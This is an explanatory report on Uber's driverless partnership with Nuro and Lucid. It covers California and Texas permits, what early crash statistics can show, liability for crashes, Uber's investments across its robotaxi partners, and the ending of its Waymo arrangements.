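Developers do some of their testing away from public roads. In simulation, engineers can repeat a dangerous scene and change one detail at a time. For example, a simulated pedestrian might step off the curb a tenth of a second later in each run until the car can no longer stop in time. The results depend on how accurately the simulation represents sensors and people, so developers also test real cars, including their brakes, on closed courses.

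*Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nuro used both methods before it removed the operators. Its driverless tests on a closed course in Las Vegas included encounters with pedestrians and right-of-way violations. Both situations are relevant to the Tempe crash, but Faisal doesn't report how Nuro's cars performed.

The Gravity began driving itself on public roads with safety operators in December 2025. By June 2026 Nuro was running these tests around the clock in Houston and the Bay Area. Uber employees had been ordering rides since April, with an operator behind the wheel.

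Also in April, California's DMV permitted driverless testing of the Gravity, according to Nuro. Kothari gives the same month in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Get California Permit That Tesla Hasn't Even Applied For*, but Faisal dates the permit to May. Nuro is the better source because it received the permit. The later date probably comes from press coverage in May, when Nuro announced a second permit and mentioned the first.

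Nuro's permit limits driverless testing to Santa Clara and San Mateo counties and to 45 mph (California DMV, 2026). Nuro can test at any hour, in light rain and in light to moderate fog. The permit therefore allows testing at the speed of the Tempe crash and at night, when the crash happened. ATG's own limits ruled out both when it resumed testing in December 2018.

On November 24, 2026, about seven months after Nuro received the permit, the partners announced driverless tests in Palo Alto and three neighboring cities, all in Santa Clara County. Nuro will need the DMV's approval before sending driverless cars into San Francisco. In Houston, operators were still behind the wheel, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026).

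Because there is no driver to ask, the Gravity's cabin screen shows passengers the car's planned path and why it has stopped, such as to wait for pedestrians. Passengers can also contact support or request that the car pull over. Uber employees will be the first to try these features in driverless cars.

### The permits Nuro needs before it can charge passengers

In California, the DMV decides whether a robotaxi may drive itself on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in it. A developer has to get its DMV permit first, according to Commissioner Matthew Baker's proposed ruling, *Track 1A Decision* (2026).

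Both agencies issue separate permits for testing and for regular service, which they call deployment. The CPUC's test permits, known as pilot permits, let companies give rides but not charge fares, while its deployment permits allow both, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *California Issues First Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Permit*.

| Approval | What it allows | Nuro's position |
|---|---|---|
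| DMV testing permit with an operator | Tests on any public road in California | Has it |
| DMV driverless testing permit | Tests in two counties at up to 45 mph | Has had it for the Gravity since April 2026 |
| CPUC drivered pilot permit | Free rides with a safety operator | Has had it since May 7, 2026 |
| CPUC driverless pilot permit | Free rides without an operator | Not among the permits announced in May 2026 |
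| DMV deployment permit | Regular service | Has one for 25 to 35 mph, vehicle not named |
| CPUC driverless deployment permit | Paid rides without an operator | Had not applied by May 2026 |

Under the pilot permit terms in the CPUC's *Class P Charter-Party Permit* (2026), Nuro can't take money for rides in test cars. Every car in the program must have someone at the wheel with a DMV test operator permit. The cars also can't serve an airport without its consent, which would rule out a common type of trip.

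Uber employees were riding in the cars before the CPUC issued this permit. State law defines the carriers the CPUC regulates as those that carry people for compensation, so free rides for a partner's employees may not have required a permit.

Electrek's *Nuro secures California driverless permit for Lucid Gravity Uber robotaxis* reported in May that the planned service still needed a DMV deployment permit and the CPUC's driverless permit, and that Nuro had applied for neither. Nuro already has a DMV deployment permit, but that one probably dates from its delivery business.

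The CPUC may take longer to approve driverless deployment than the partners' schedule allows. Its staff review the application and draft a resolution, and the commissioners then vote. The dates below come from the CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* (2026).

| First application for driverless deployment | Filed | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
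| Cruise | November 5, 2021 | June 2, 2022 | 209 |
| Waymo | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | 241 |

At that pace, Nuro would have had to apply by early August or early September 2026 to get approval by March 31, 2027, the end of the quarter in which the partners plan to launch. The staff may work faster now that they have experience, and two of Waymo's later requests to expand its service took only 42 and 54 days. But Waymo's next request, which covered new areas and a new vehicle, took more than six months. Waymo filed it on January 28, 2026, and the CPUC staff issued their decision on August 14 (Huneycutt, 2026).

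The partners could also open to the public in the first quarter with a more limited service than the paid driverless one they have promised. They could offer free rides under a driverless pilot permit, or charge for rides with an operator on board under a separate deployment permit.

Nuro also has to change the registration of its Gravity test cars, which use manufacturer plates meant for testing and demonstrations. The CPUC has exempted the cars from commercial registration for up to 12 months, but only for the pilot program. Changing the registration should be simpler than getting the two deployment approvals. The Gravity has a steering wheel and other standard controls, so Nuro shouldn't need a federal exemption like the one it got for its R2 delivery vehicle.

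### How Texas differs

The partners plan to open in Houston in mid-2027. Kothari notes that Texas has far fewer regulatory hurdles than California. Texas has no equivalent of the CPUC's review, in which commissioners vote on each developer's driverless passenger service.

A 2017 Texas law stopped cities from regulating automated vehicles. It allowed driverless cars on public roads if they could obey traffic laws, carried a recording device and had insurance. In 2025 the state added an authorization requirement for commercial driverless services, which doesn't apply to companies testing with safety operators. To get the authorization, a company certifies that its cars meet the requirements and gives emergency services a plan for dealing with the cars. The Texas DMV can suspend the authorization if the cars endanger the public.

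Texas thus relies mostly on a company's own statements before launch, much as Arizona did in March 2018, and on enforcement afterward. The Texas law, however, explicitly lets regulators stop an unsafe service.

If California's approvals take eight months, Houston could be the first place where the partners can charge for driverless rides. But driving there may not be easier, because Nuro's California permit covers only light rain, and Houston gets about 50 inches of rain a year, much of it in heavy storms.

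### The delayed launch and Uber's payments

In January 2026 the partners aimed to carry customers before the end of the year, and Faisal notes that this was still the plan in June. They now expect to launch in the first quarter of 2027. One of Roy's sources told Reuters that Uber makes some payments only when Nuro reaches agreed targets. The delay could affect those payments.

| Target | Expected | Position after the November announcement |
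|---|---|---|
| Driverless testing | Later in 2026 | Under way in four Bay Area cities |
| Passengers in driverless cars | By the end of 2026 | Employee rides due "in the coming months" |
| Expansion of the service | 2027 | Bay Area launch due by March, Houston in mid-2027 |

Samarth Kejriwal, Uber's global head of autonomous mobility, gave the estimate for the first driverless passenger rides. Nuro could still meet the second target with a few rides in December if Uber's contract counts employees as passengers. If the passengers must be members of the public, Nuro will almost certainly miss the target, because the public launch is not due until 2027.

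Nuro had permission to remove the operators in April but kept testing with them for months, even though driverless testing was one of the targets. This is some evidence that the payments haven't led Nuro to rush. The later delay to the public launch is weaker evidence, because Nuro still lacked approvals for paid driverless rides in May and might have missed the 2026 date even if it considered the cars ready.

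### What Nuro's safety record can show

The partners have released little that would let an outsider judge how well the Gravity drives. Kothari says the test fleet has more than 100 cars, but neither Kothari nor GeekRadar reports how far the cars have driven or how often operators had to take over. Nuro's figure of more than a million autonomous miles without an at-fault incident dates from 2024, before it began testing the Gravity. Whether a crash counts as "at-fault" is also a matter of judgment.

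Official crash reports are a better source because developers can't publish only the flattering ones. California's DMV posts the reports that companies file about crashes during testing. Since 2021 the federal regulator NHTSA has also required developers to report crashes involving automated driving systems. But these reports are hard to interpret without mileage, since two crashes would be a poor record over 50,000 miles but a good one over five million. The descriptions matter too, because a robotaxi hit from behind at a red light may have done nothing wrong.

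A developer can also publish a safety case, a structured argument that its system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. In a safety case for the Gravity, Nuro would have to explain why it believes the car can drive at 45 mph in the dark, which tests support that belief, and what results would make it stop. Nuro's 2018 safety self-assessment covered small delivery vehicles with nobody inside, so it is weak evidence for the safety of an SUV that carries passengers at nearly twice the speed.

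Even a perfect record in the first months of driverless testing would reveal little about the risk of a fatal crash. Suppose 100 cars each drive 100 miles a day without an operator, for a total of 10,000 miles a day. In 90 days, they would cover 900,000 miles. American roads have roughly one death for every 80 million miles, so the expected number of deaths with human drivers would be:

900,000 ÷ 80,000,000 = about 0.011

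If the software were ten times as dangerous as human drivers, the expected number of deaths in those 90 days would be 0.11, and the chance of no deaths would still be about 89%. Nuro would therefore probably have no deaths whether its software was much safer than human drivers or much more dangerous.

As a statistical rule of thumb, a developer can show with 95% confidence that an event is no more frequent than a given rate by driving about three times the average distance between events at that rate without one occurring. Here, that means 240 million miles without a death.

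| Driverless fleet | Miles a day | Time to drive 240 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cars, 100 miles each | 10,000 | 66 years |
| 1,000 cars, 200 miles each | 200,000 | 3.3 years |
| 35,000 cars, 200 miles each | 7 million | 34 days |

Uber's full order of 35,000 cars could supply the evidence in about a month, but only once all of them were on the road. Changes to the system also make old mileage less relevant. Kothari reports, for example, that the cars in the driverless tests have newer hardware and software than those in the earlier supervised phase.

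The national death rate is also a rough benchmark. It includes deaths on freeways, in old cars and in crashes caused by drunk drivers, while the Gravity is a new car on Silicon Valley streets. A fair comparison would use human drivers on the same streets at the same times of day.

Minor crashes provide evidence sooner because they are much more common. American police record roughly one crash for every 500,000 miles driven. If the 100 cars drove 1.5 million miles over five months without a crash serious enough for police to record, Nuro would have fairly good evidence that they were no worse than average at avoiding ordinary crashes. The cars might still fail in a rare situation. ATG's fleet had driven the Tempe loop about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles, before one of its cars hit and killed Herzberg there.

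### How the safeguards compare with those of 2018

The clearest public account of Nuro's safeguards is a letter Nuro (2026) sent to the CPUC in April asking for the exemption from commercial registration. Nuro's chief legal officer, James Owens, signed the accompanying statement under penalty of perjury.

| Safeguard | ATG in March 2018 | Nuro in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | One per car, who also recorded software errors | A trained operator on every pilot ride; none in driverless tests |
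| Monitoring of operators | Cameras, but supervisors rarely watched the video | Supervision promised; method not described |
| Emergency braking | Volvo's system off; a one-second delay in ATG's | Nuro's system requests braking and Lucid's car carries it out |
| Permits | None needed in Arizona with an operator on board | Required by both California agencies |
| Reporting | Voluntary federal safety assessments | Mandatory federal crash reports; data for California agencies |

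Owens's promises are somewhat credible because he could be prosecuted for a false statement. But Nuro wrote the letter to prove that its Gravity cars, on manufacturer plates, would operate the same way as its commercially registered Toyota Priuses. Owens promises that training and supervision won't depend on a car's plates, which Nuro could honor even if supervision were weak in both sets of cars. The letter doesn't mention cameras that check whether operators are watching the road.

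Driverless testing avoids the danger of relying on an inattentive operator, but it also leaves no operator in the vehicle to intervene. Nuro's remote staff react too slowly to prevent a sudden crash, so the software and brakes have to prevent it without human help.

The braking arrangement is better than ATG's in at least one respect, because Lucid designed the Gravity to take commands from an automated driving system. Nuro's system sends the car a target rate of deceleration, and the car splits the braking between its electric motors and hydraulic brakes, GeekRadar reports. Sensors send the system data on how much braking force is available.

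That division doesn't make clear whether the Gravity's own emergency braking stays active while the Nuro Driver is in control, or which system takes priority if they conflict. Nuro hasn't disclosed whether its software delays hard braking to rule out a false alarm, as ATG's did. These details matter more for judging the car's safety than the number of sensors on its roof.

Permits are the biggest change since Uber tested without them in San Francisco and Arizona. California now approves particular vehicles for particular counties and speeds, and can withdraw or narrow that approval. Kelety (2026) reported on November 17, in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, that the DMV had taken Waymo's cars off the freeways after recent incidents, calling them an "imminent hazard." Waymo has far more driverless experience than Nuro, so the ban shows that regulators will act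 against a leading company and that long experience doesn't rule out new problems.

A permit can't guarantee safety. California had already approved Cruise's driverless service when one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, and the DMV then suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Regulators depend heavily on information from the companies they oversee. According to Baker, the CPUC added reporting requirements for pilot and deployment programs in November 2024. These should make it harder for a developer to hide a pattern of problems.

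### Who answers for a crash

During testing, Nuro is responsible to California's regulators. The DMV lists Nuro, rather than Lucid, as the manufacturer of the automated Gravity. The CPUC permit names Nuro as the carrier, even if a passenger orders the car through Uber. Nuro must insure the cars and can't transfer the permit without permission, and the CPUC can suspend or revoke the permit. California also requires developers to show that they can pay at least $5 million for injuries and damage from their tests.

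It is less clear who will answer to the CPUC once paid service begins. Uber or its fleet partners will own and operate the cars, according to Stocktwits' *LCID-UBER Partnership Accelerates After Nuro Lands Key California Permit for Gravity Robotaxis*. The CPUC requires a carrier to own or lease the vehicles it uses. It has made exceptions for vehicles that belong to a carrier's parent company, but Uber isn't Nuro's parent. Nuro could lease the cars from Uber and remain the carrier, or Uber could seek permission to be the carrier itself, which would make it directly answerable for the service it sells.

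An injured person can sue any company that may have contributed to the crash, whether or not it holds a permit. Responsibility would depend on what went wrong:

- If Nuro's software failed to predict a pedestrian's path and never requested braking, the claim would fall mainly on Nuro.
- If the software requested enough braking but the car didn't deliver it, the claim would fall mainly on Lucid or a parts supplier.
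- If Uber's depot sent the car out with worn brakes or a dirty sensor, the claim would fall mainly on Uber or its fleet partner.

The car's records should help separate the first two cases. A car at 45 mph stops in about 34 meters if it slows by six meters per second each second, but needs about 50 meters if it slows by only four. If the records show that Nuro's system requested six and the car delivered four, investigators will know where to look for the fault.

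Uber would find it harder to avoid responsibility for robotaxis than for human drivers, whom it treats as independent providers. If it owns the robotaxi and runs the depot, it can't blame an independent driver for poor maintenance. Passengers may have to take their claims to private arbitration, because Uber's terms send many disputes there, but a pedestrian like Herzberg would not have agreed to those terms.

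State law also affects how much each company might have to pay. Suppose a crash causes $2 million in medical costs and lost earnings and $1 million in pain and suffering, and a court finds Nuro 70% responsible, Lucid 20% and Uber 10%. In an ordinary negligence case in California, the injured person can collect all the financial losses from any responsible company, but only that company's share of the damages for pain and suffering. Uber could therefore owe up to $2.1 million. In Texas, a company generally owes only its own share unless it is more than 50% responsible, so Uber would owe $300,000, while Nuro could owe the full $3 million.

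| Company | Share of fault | Most it could owe in California | Most it could owe in Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro | 70% | $2.7 million | $3 million |
| Lucid | 20% | $2.2 million | $0.6 million |
| Uber | 10% | $2.1 million | $0.3 million |

The injured person could collect no more than $3 million in total, and a company that paid more than its share could seek the excess from the others. The rule matters most if one of the companies runs out of money. In this example, Uber could have to pay for Nuro's or Lucid's mistakes in California but not in Texas. Stricter rules can apply to claims that a product was defective. The partners may also have agreed to divide the costs differently, but their contracts and insurance policies are not public.

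Criminal responsibility would be harder to assign. Prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez because she was in the driver's seat and looking away from the road. A driverless car has no such person, so they would have to build a case against a company, a manager or a remote worker. Polk's decision not to charge Uber in 2019 suggests how difficult that might be. For traffic violations, a California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when no one is driving.

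Uber is also partly responsible for deciding when a partner's cars are safe enough for its customers. In his November statement, Kejriwal said the companies would refine their operations, infrastructure and cabin experience before the first driverless passenger rides. He didn't name a test that Nuro had to pass or an outside expert who would check the result. Uber may have strict private requirements, but riders can't judge them.

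### Does dividing the work blur responsibility?

Critics of such partnerships can point out that each company understands a different part of the operation. Nuro knows the software, Lucid the car, and Uber the daily condition of the fleet, but a hazard may involve all three. For instance, a sensor might lose accuracy after hundreds of washes at a depot, a problem that Nuro never tested for and Lucid never considered. Each company could reasonably believe that another was responsible for noticing it. After a crash, each would have a financial reason to blame the others.

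Uber can withhold money from Nuro if driverless service starts late, but Nuro's permits are at risk if it starts too early. Because Uber can put pressure on the schedule without risking its own permit, it has less reason to be cautious.

Uber's own history is the best evidence that keeping the work in one company doesn't guarantee clear responsibility for safety. ATG did all this work itself, yet nobody there was responsible for the risks as a whole, and a court punished only Vasquez. Separate companies have to write down what each will supply, which can expose a gap that colleagues in one company might overlook. Lucid and Uber also have a reason to question Nuro's work, because a fatal crash would damage all three.

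The reply is convincing for technical faults, since the partners can record every command that passes between Nuro's system and Lucid's car, but less so for business decisions. The NTSB learned from questioning ATG's staff why ATG had cut its test crews. Investigators would need the payment terms and the messages between Uber and Nuro to find out whether pressure from Uber had led Nuro to shorten its testing.

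## Uber's other partners and the risks of relying on them

After handing ATG to Aurora in January 2021, Uber held a stake in that one developer and expected it to supply robotaxis. Aurora put freight first, so Uber looked for other developers. It added Waymo's cars to its app in Phoenix in 2023 and has added partners quickly since. In August 2026, in Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) and the accompanying written remarks, Khosrowshahi and his finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, named 12 companies that develop, build or operate driverless cars for Uber's network: Waymo, Nuro, Lucid, Wayve, Baidu, Zoox, Pony, Verne, Rivian, Nvidia, WeRide and Autobrains. A thirteenth partner, the carmaker Stellantis, will build the first 5,000 cars in an alliance with Uber and Nvidia, according to PYMNTS's *Uber Looks to AI and Autonomous Vehicles to Drive Next-Gen Growth*.

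### What Uber gives each partner

Uber's least expensive partnerships are listings on its app, where the developer supplies the cars, Uber finds the riders, and the two split the fare. Uber also buys shares in other partners and orders vehicles from carmakers. Some partners have more than one of these arrangements with Uber.

| What Uber gives | Examples | What Uber can lose |
|---|---|---|
| A listing on its app | Waymo, Baidu, Zoox | The rides those cars would have provided |
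| Money in return for shares | Nuro, Wayve, Lucid, Rivian | The value of the shares |
| Orders for vehicles | Lucid, Rivian, Stellantis | Its supply of cars, and the resale value of those it has bought |

Baidu, the Chinese search company, runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go. In July 2025 it agreed to put thousands of cars on Uber's app outside the United States and mainland China. Uber did not announce any purchase of shares as part of the deal. A year later, Uber expected Baidu's cars to be available to Uber customers in London by the end of 2026.

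Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a robotaxi without a steering wheel and offers rides through its own app. Uber planned to add Zoox's cars in Las Vegas by the end of 2026. Zoox has a wealthy owner, its own cars and its own customers, so it could leave Uber about as easily as Waymo can.

Wayve, a London startup, trains a neural network to drive and licenses it to carmakers. Uber took part in Wayve's $1.2 billion funding round in February 2026 and promised up to $300 million more as Wayve's cars enter service on Uber's app. In August Wayve's cars received private hire licences in London. Uber planned to launch there within weeks and in Tokyo by the end of the year.

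Rivian, an American maker of electric trucks and SUVs, is developing its own automated driving system, so a single company would supply both the software and the car. In March 2026, Uber agreed to invest up to $1.25 billion in Rivian through 2031, most of which depends on targets. The deal also covers 10,000 robotaxis based on Rivian's R2 SUV, with an option on 40,000 more. Khosrowshahi expects the first in 2028, "perhaps" in San Francisco and Miami. Uber's maximum investment in Rivian is more than twice what it has promised Nuro, and Rivian's cars are expected at least a year later than Nuro's.

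Uber also gives its partners driving data. Its AV Labs team is putting hundreds of sensor-equipped cars on the road to record the situations that ride services meet most often, such as pickups. Khosrowshahi argues that each developer now has to collect its own examples of rare events, while Uber could collect them once for everybody. That should save money, but a recording is most useful to a developer whose cameras and lidar sit in similar positions. Uber wrote that AV Labs "is not an effort to rebuild the autonomous driver." But the team does revive one part of ATG's work, and Uber would need such data if it ever decided to build its own self-driving system again.

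### What the $10 billion would pay for

Uber expects to commit more than $10 billion "over the coming years" but has not said how many. The money will go to shares in other companies, infrastructure such as depots, and offtake commitments, which are promises to buy what a manufacturer produces.

Krishnamurthy told analysts that Uber had already announced most of these investments with its partners. The $10 billion therefore covers most of the earlier deals, probably including those with Nuro and Lucid. He said Uber's shares in software companies usually come with milestones and put Uber at the "front of the line" when a developer is ready to carry passengers.

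The announced investments in four partners give a rough idea of the division:

| Partner | Uber's announced or reported investment |
|---|---|
| Rivian | Up to $1.25 billion |
| Nuro | Close to $0.5 billion |
| Lucid | $0.5 billion |
| Wayve | Up to $0.3 billion, plus an undisclosed part of the February round |
| **Total** | **About $2.55 billion** |

That leaves roughly $7.5 billion for vehicles, depots and shares in other partners. Uber says its partners have committed about 120,000 vehicles to its network. Khosrowshahi put the price of Lucid's robotaxi at $70,000 to $80,000. At $75,000 each, 120,000 cars would cost $9 billion, so the $7.5 billion wouldn't cover them all even if Uber built no depots. Some of the cars will belong to developers, and Uber is looking for outside investors to finance others.

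Uber can afford its own part. Spending $10 billion over five years would come to $2 billion a year, about a fifth of the $10.1 billion in free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and equipment) that it generated in the year to June 2026. But Uber also aims to spend about half its free cash flow on buying back shares, and it has agreed to buy the rest of Delivery Hero, a German food delivery company, using cash and debt.

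Krishnamurthy also said that for every dollar Uber had invested, its partners had raised another $2.50 from other investors. That average may well be right, because Wayve's round alone was four times the size of Uber's later $300 million promise, but it doesn't describe Nuro. To match it on a full $500 million investment from Uber, Nuro would have to raise $1.25 billion from others, and its whole Series E came to $203 million. It also isn't clear that Uber attracted the outside money. Nuro's earlier backers put in $106 million in April 2025, three months before Nuro announced the deal with Uber. They may have known the deal was coming, but some of them would probably have invested anyway.

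### From 700 cars to 120,000

Far fewer cars are in service than were promised. On November 4, 2026, Khosrowshahi said that about 700 fully autonomous vehicles would be on Uber's platform by the end of the year, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). He also forecast more than 2,000, which the French report translates as "by 2027." Insider Monkey's *Uber Expects More Than 2,000 Driverless Vehicles in 2027* has "in 2027," which is likelier because "by 2027" would give both forecasts the same deadline.

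Khosrowshahi said on the August call that robotaxis on Uber's app often complete between the mid-20s and low 30s of trips a day. At 28 trips per car, the three fleets compare with Uber's business as follows:

| Fleet | Trips a week | Share of Uber's 300 million weekly trips |
|---|---|---|
| 700 cars, end of 2026 | 137,000 | 0.05% |
| 2,000 cars, 2027 | 392,000 | 0.13% |
| 120,000 cars, no date given | 23.5 million | 7.8% |

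Uber's total includes food deliveries, so the share of passenger rides would be higher. Even so, robotaxis will make almost no difference to Uber's results in 2027. To grow from 2,000 cars at the end of that year to 120,000, Uber would have to double the fleet every year through 2033, or nearly triple it every year through 2031.

The 120,000 figure is also less firm than it sounds, because it is a total of commitments by partners, some of whom don't yet make the car in question. Lucid's 35,000 vehicles would be 29% of it, and Lucid has delayed its midsize model until 2027. Rivian's 10,000 would be another 8%. Uber hasn't published a breakdown, so it is unclear whether the total also counts options like the one on 40,000 more Rivians.

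Uber has done better on the number of cities. In November 2025 it expected robotaxis in at least 10 cities by the end of 2026, according to TheFly's *Uber sees AV deployments in at least 10 cities*. By August 2026 it had seven and was aiming for as many as 15. But Uber counts a city even if it has only a few cars and they still have safety operators. Uber's 700 cars, some of which are Waymo's, would average 47 per city across 15 cities. Waymo's roughly 4,000 vehicles average around 300 per metropolitan area across more than a dozen areas.

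### How Uber's stakes moved its profits in 2026

At the end of June 2026, Uber valued its stakes in other companies at $12.5 billion. Accounting rules require Uber to include most changes in that value in net income, even when it hasn't sold anything.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating income | $1.9 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Change in the value of stakes, before tax | Gain of $1.6 billion | Loss of $476 million |
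| Net income | $2.4 billion | $512 million |

Uber's net income fell by almost four-fifths in three months, according to these figures from Uber and secwatch.observer. Most of the fall came from Uber's stakes rather than from rides or deliveries. The stakes went from a large gain to a loss, a swing of about $2.1 billion, while operating income fell by $0.5 billion. Over the same period, adjusted EBITDA, which leaves out the stakes and some operating costs such as depreciation, rose from $2.8 billion to $3.0 billion.

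Robotaxi developers probably account for only part of these swings. Most of the $12.5 billion is in listed companies, including Didi and Aurora, and Uber spent about $4 billion in the second quarter alone building its position in Delivery Hero. A drop of just under 4% in the whole portfolio's value would produce a loss as large as the third quarter's.

Uber's full commitment to Nuro is also about 4% of that portfolio. If Uber paid all of it and Nuro then failed completely, the write-off would be about as large as the third-quarter loss. Shareholders would notice, but the write-off would not endanger Uber. Losing the cars that depend on Nuro's software would harm Uber more.

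### The Waymo partnership

Uber's ride agreement with Waymo is the best test of its strategy, because Waymo has the most developed robotaxi service in the United States and doesn't need Uber's money. In Phoenix, riders could get a Waymo car through either company's app. In Austin and Atlanta, where service began in 2025, Waymo agreed to offer its cars only through Uber, which also took on cleaning and repairs.

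The Phoenix arrangement was the first to end. Popa (2026), in *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years*, reported on June 29 that Waymo's cars were no longer available on Uber's app. Washenko (2026), in *Uber is no longer offering Waymo rides in Phoenix*, suggested that Uber might now rely more on "its own robotaxis." Uber would own those cars, but Nuro or another outside developer would still supply the automated driving system.

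In July, Waymo told Uber that it would open its own app to riders in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028. *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (Popa, 2026) reports that an Uber spokesperson confirmed the notice and said Uber would then be free to offer other developers' cars in both cities. Uber's shares fell more than 4% that day, to below $66. With about two billion shares outstanding, the drop cut Uber's market value by more than $5 billion, over ten times the Nuro commitment. Rides in two cities can't be worth that much, so investors were presumably reacting to what the notice implied about other cities.

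The notice leaves the partnership in place until the agreement ends in May 2028, despite headlines such as Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026). Under the agreement, Waymo can enter the two cities independently from January 2028 at the earliest. Both dates come from IT之家's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Uber will keep listing Waymo's cars while the agreement lasts, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028*. Riders should therefore be able to use either app for about four months.

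#### What each company complains about

People familiar with the dispute told the Financial Times that Waymo was unhappy with Uber's routing and with how clean it kept the cars. They blamed Uber's routing when a group of Waymo cars got lost in Atlanta in May 2026. Uber's app matches riders with cars and Waymo's software does the driving, so either company could have contributed, and nobody has published the records that would settle the question.

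Uber complained that Waymo restricted how it could deploy the cars. It also wrote to Waymo about cars that illegally passed school buses. The school bus complaint has independent support, since in December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars, nearly its whole fleet, because of that fault.

Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, made a different objection in a November interview. She called booking a Waymo through Uber a "crapshoot" because riders have no guarantee of getting one. For example, if a city's riders made 50,000 requests a day and 200 robotaxis each completed 28 rides, the robotaxis would serve 5,600 requests, or about 11%, and human drivers would serve the rest.

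Uber keeps robotaxis busy by drawing on far more ride requests than they can serve, so any one rider is unlikely to get a robotaxi. Better service from Uber wouldn't fix this. Waymo wants people to choose its cars by name and come back for them, but in Uber's app its cars are just one of several ways to fill a request. A developer with no brand among riders, like Nuro, has much less reason to mind.

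Uber and Waymo have also lobbied against each other. In New Jersey, Uber proposed that during a three-year pilot, human drivers should provide at least 85% of the trips on any robotaxi platform. A company would need about 5,700 human-driven trips for every 1,000 robotaxi trips. Uber could easily meet that requirement, but Waymo's app could not because it has no human drivers. Waymo supported high license fees for new robotaxi operators, which would burden a newcomer with 100 cars much more than a company like Waymo that can spread the fee over thousands.

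Khosrowshahi told analysts in August that lawmakers had real concerns about jobs, safety and congestion, and that "sometimes you got to slow down" to get lasting rules. The school bus violations justify the safety concern, and he may mean what he said. But a slow rollout also gives Uber's partners time to catch up with Waymo, so his advice deserves the same suspicion as Waymo's fees.

#### What the split implies for Uber

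Uber predicts that developers with their own apps will also connect their cars to its network, as hotels sell rooms both on their own websites and through travel agents. The closest test of that prediction is Phoenix, where Waymo offered rides through both its own app and Uber's for three years, then stopped using Uber's. In the other two cities, Waymo plans to offer rides through its own app as soon as the contract allows.

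This is strong evidence about Waymo but weaker evidence about other developers, because smaller ones can't easily attract riders to a new app. Even Waymo hasn't ruled out intermediaries, since it agreed in 2025 to offer its cars in Nashville through Lyft as well as directly. Uber also gains from the split, because the exclusive arrangement kept other developers' robotaxis off its app in Austin and Atlanta. Khosrowshahi told analysts that Uber did not want to depend on one partner.

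### Uber's case for its network

Uber compares robotaxis with AI models. A few years ago many people expected one model to dominate, but now several companies compete and others release models that anyone can download. Khosrowshahi expects the same to happen with automated driving systems, and noted that Nvidia had just released Alpamayo, a downloadable driving model. If good systems become common, developers will have to compete for access to riders, and the company with the riders can bargain for low fees.

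The comparison is only a forecast so far. In December 2026 Waymo alone had several times as many robotaxis as Uber expected from all its partners together. Uber also concedes an important difference, that developers have to get permits and run cars city by city. It takes this as proof that they need a company like Uber, but the same obstacles could leave only a few successful developers, and these would have more bargaining power than many weak ones.

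The claim that Uber keeps cars busier is easier to check. In February 2026, Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week with about 3,000 cars, or around 19 rides per car per day. Khosrowshahi's figure for Uber is in the mid-20s to low 30s. The real difference is probably smaller, because Waymo's fleet includes cars that were testing in new cities without passengers, and its total includes the rides it provided through Uber. Khosrowshahi also said "often," so the cars on Uber may provide fewer rides in some cities.

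Still, 28 rides a day would be enough to make money on reasonable assumptions. In the earlier Gravity example, the robotaxi matched a human driver's cost at about 154 miles a day, 92 of them with a passenger. A car that completes 28 rides reaches 92 passenger miles if the average ride is 3.3 miles, and many city rides are longer. But Uber can keep 700 cars busy all day by sending them where requests are most frequent. If the fleet grows to 100,000, the added cars will have to serve the remaining demand, including during slow hours.

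Uber also says that robotaxis have not hurt it where they are most common. Its trip growth sped up in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in the second quarter of 2026, and its market share in all three was higher than a year before. This is useful evidence against the fear that Waymo is already drawing riders away from Uber, but other changes may also have helped. Uber had cut prices in California with money it saved on insurance, and Los Angeles and San Francisco were among the US markets where its prices fell most. Both areas also hosted World Cup matches that June. Phoenix is the better example because it had no matches, but Uber offered Waymo's cars there for part of the quarter.

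Krishnamurthy argued that the danger is limited. Uber's 20 largest US cities provide 30% of its US gross bookings and 25% of its US profits. If robotaxi rivals took half of Uber's business in all 20, it would lose roughly an eighth of its US profits, a painful but survivable loss. The estimate holds only while rivals stay in big cities, and cheap robotaxis would eventually suit suburbs too.

### Who will own the cars

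In *Uber Earnings* (2026), Martin Szumski, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, accepts that Uber needs robotaxis but worries about how it will get them. He favors asset-light partnerships, in which someone else owns the cars. He points out that Waymo increasingly enters new American cities without Uber, and that this makes it more likely that Uber will have to finance robotaxis and keep them on its own books. He also warns that a continuing shortage of drivers abroad could force Uber to adopt robotaxis faster than it needs to, which might make each ride less profitable.

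His concern hardly matters at the fleet size planned for 2027. If Uber owned all 2,000 cars at $75,000 each, they would cost $150 million, or 1.5% of a year's free cash flow. It would matter a great deal at 120,000 cars, which would cost $9 billion and, over a five-year life, add $1.8 billion a year in depreciation. Uber's operating income was $3.3 billion in the second and third quarters of 2026, or $6.6 billion at an annual rate, so depreciation alone would equal more than a quarter of it.

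Whether that is a bad investment depends on how busy the cars are:

| Rides per car per day | Depreciation per ride |
|---|---|
| 28 | $1.47 |
| 19 | $2.16 |
| 10 | $4.11 |

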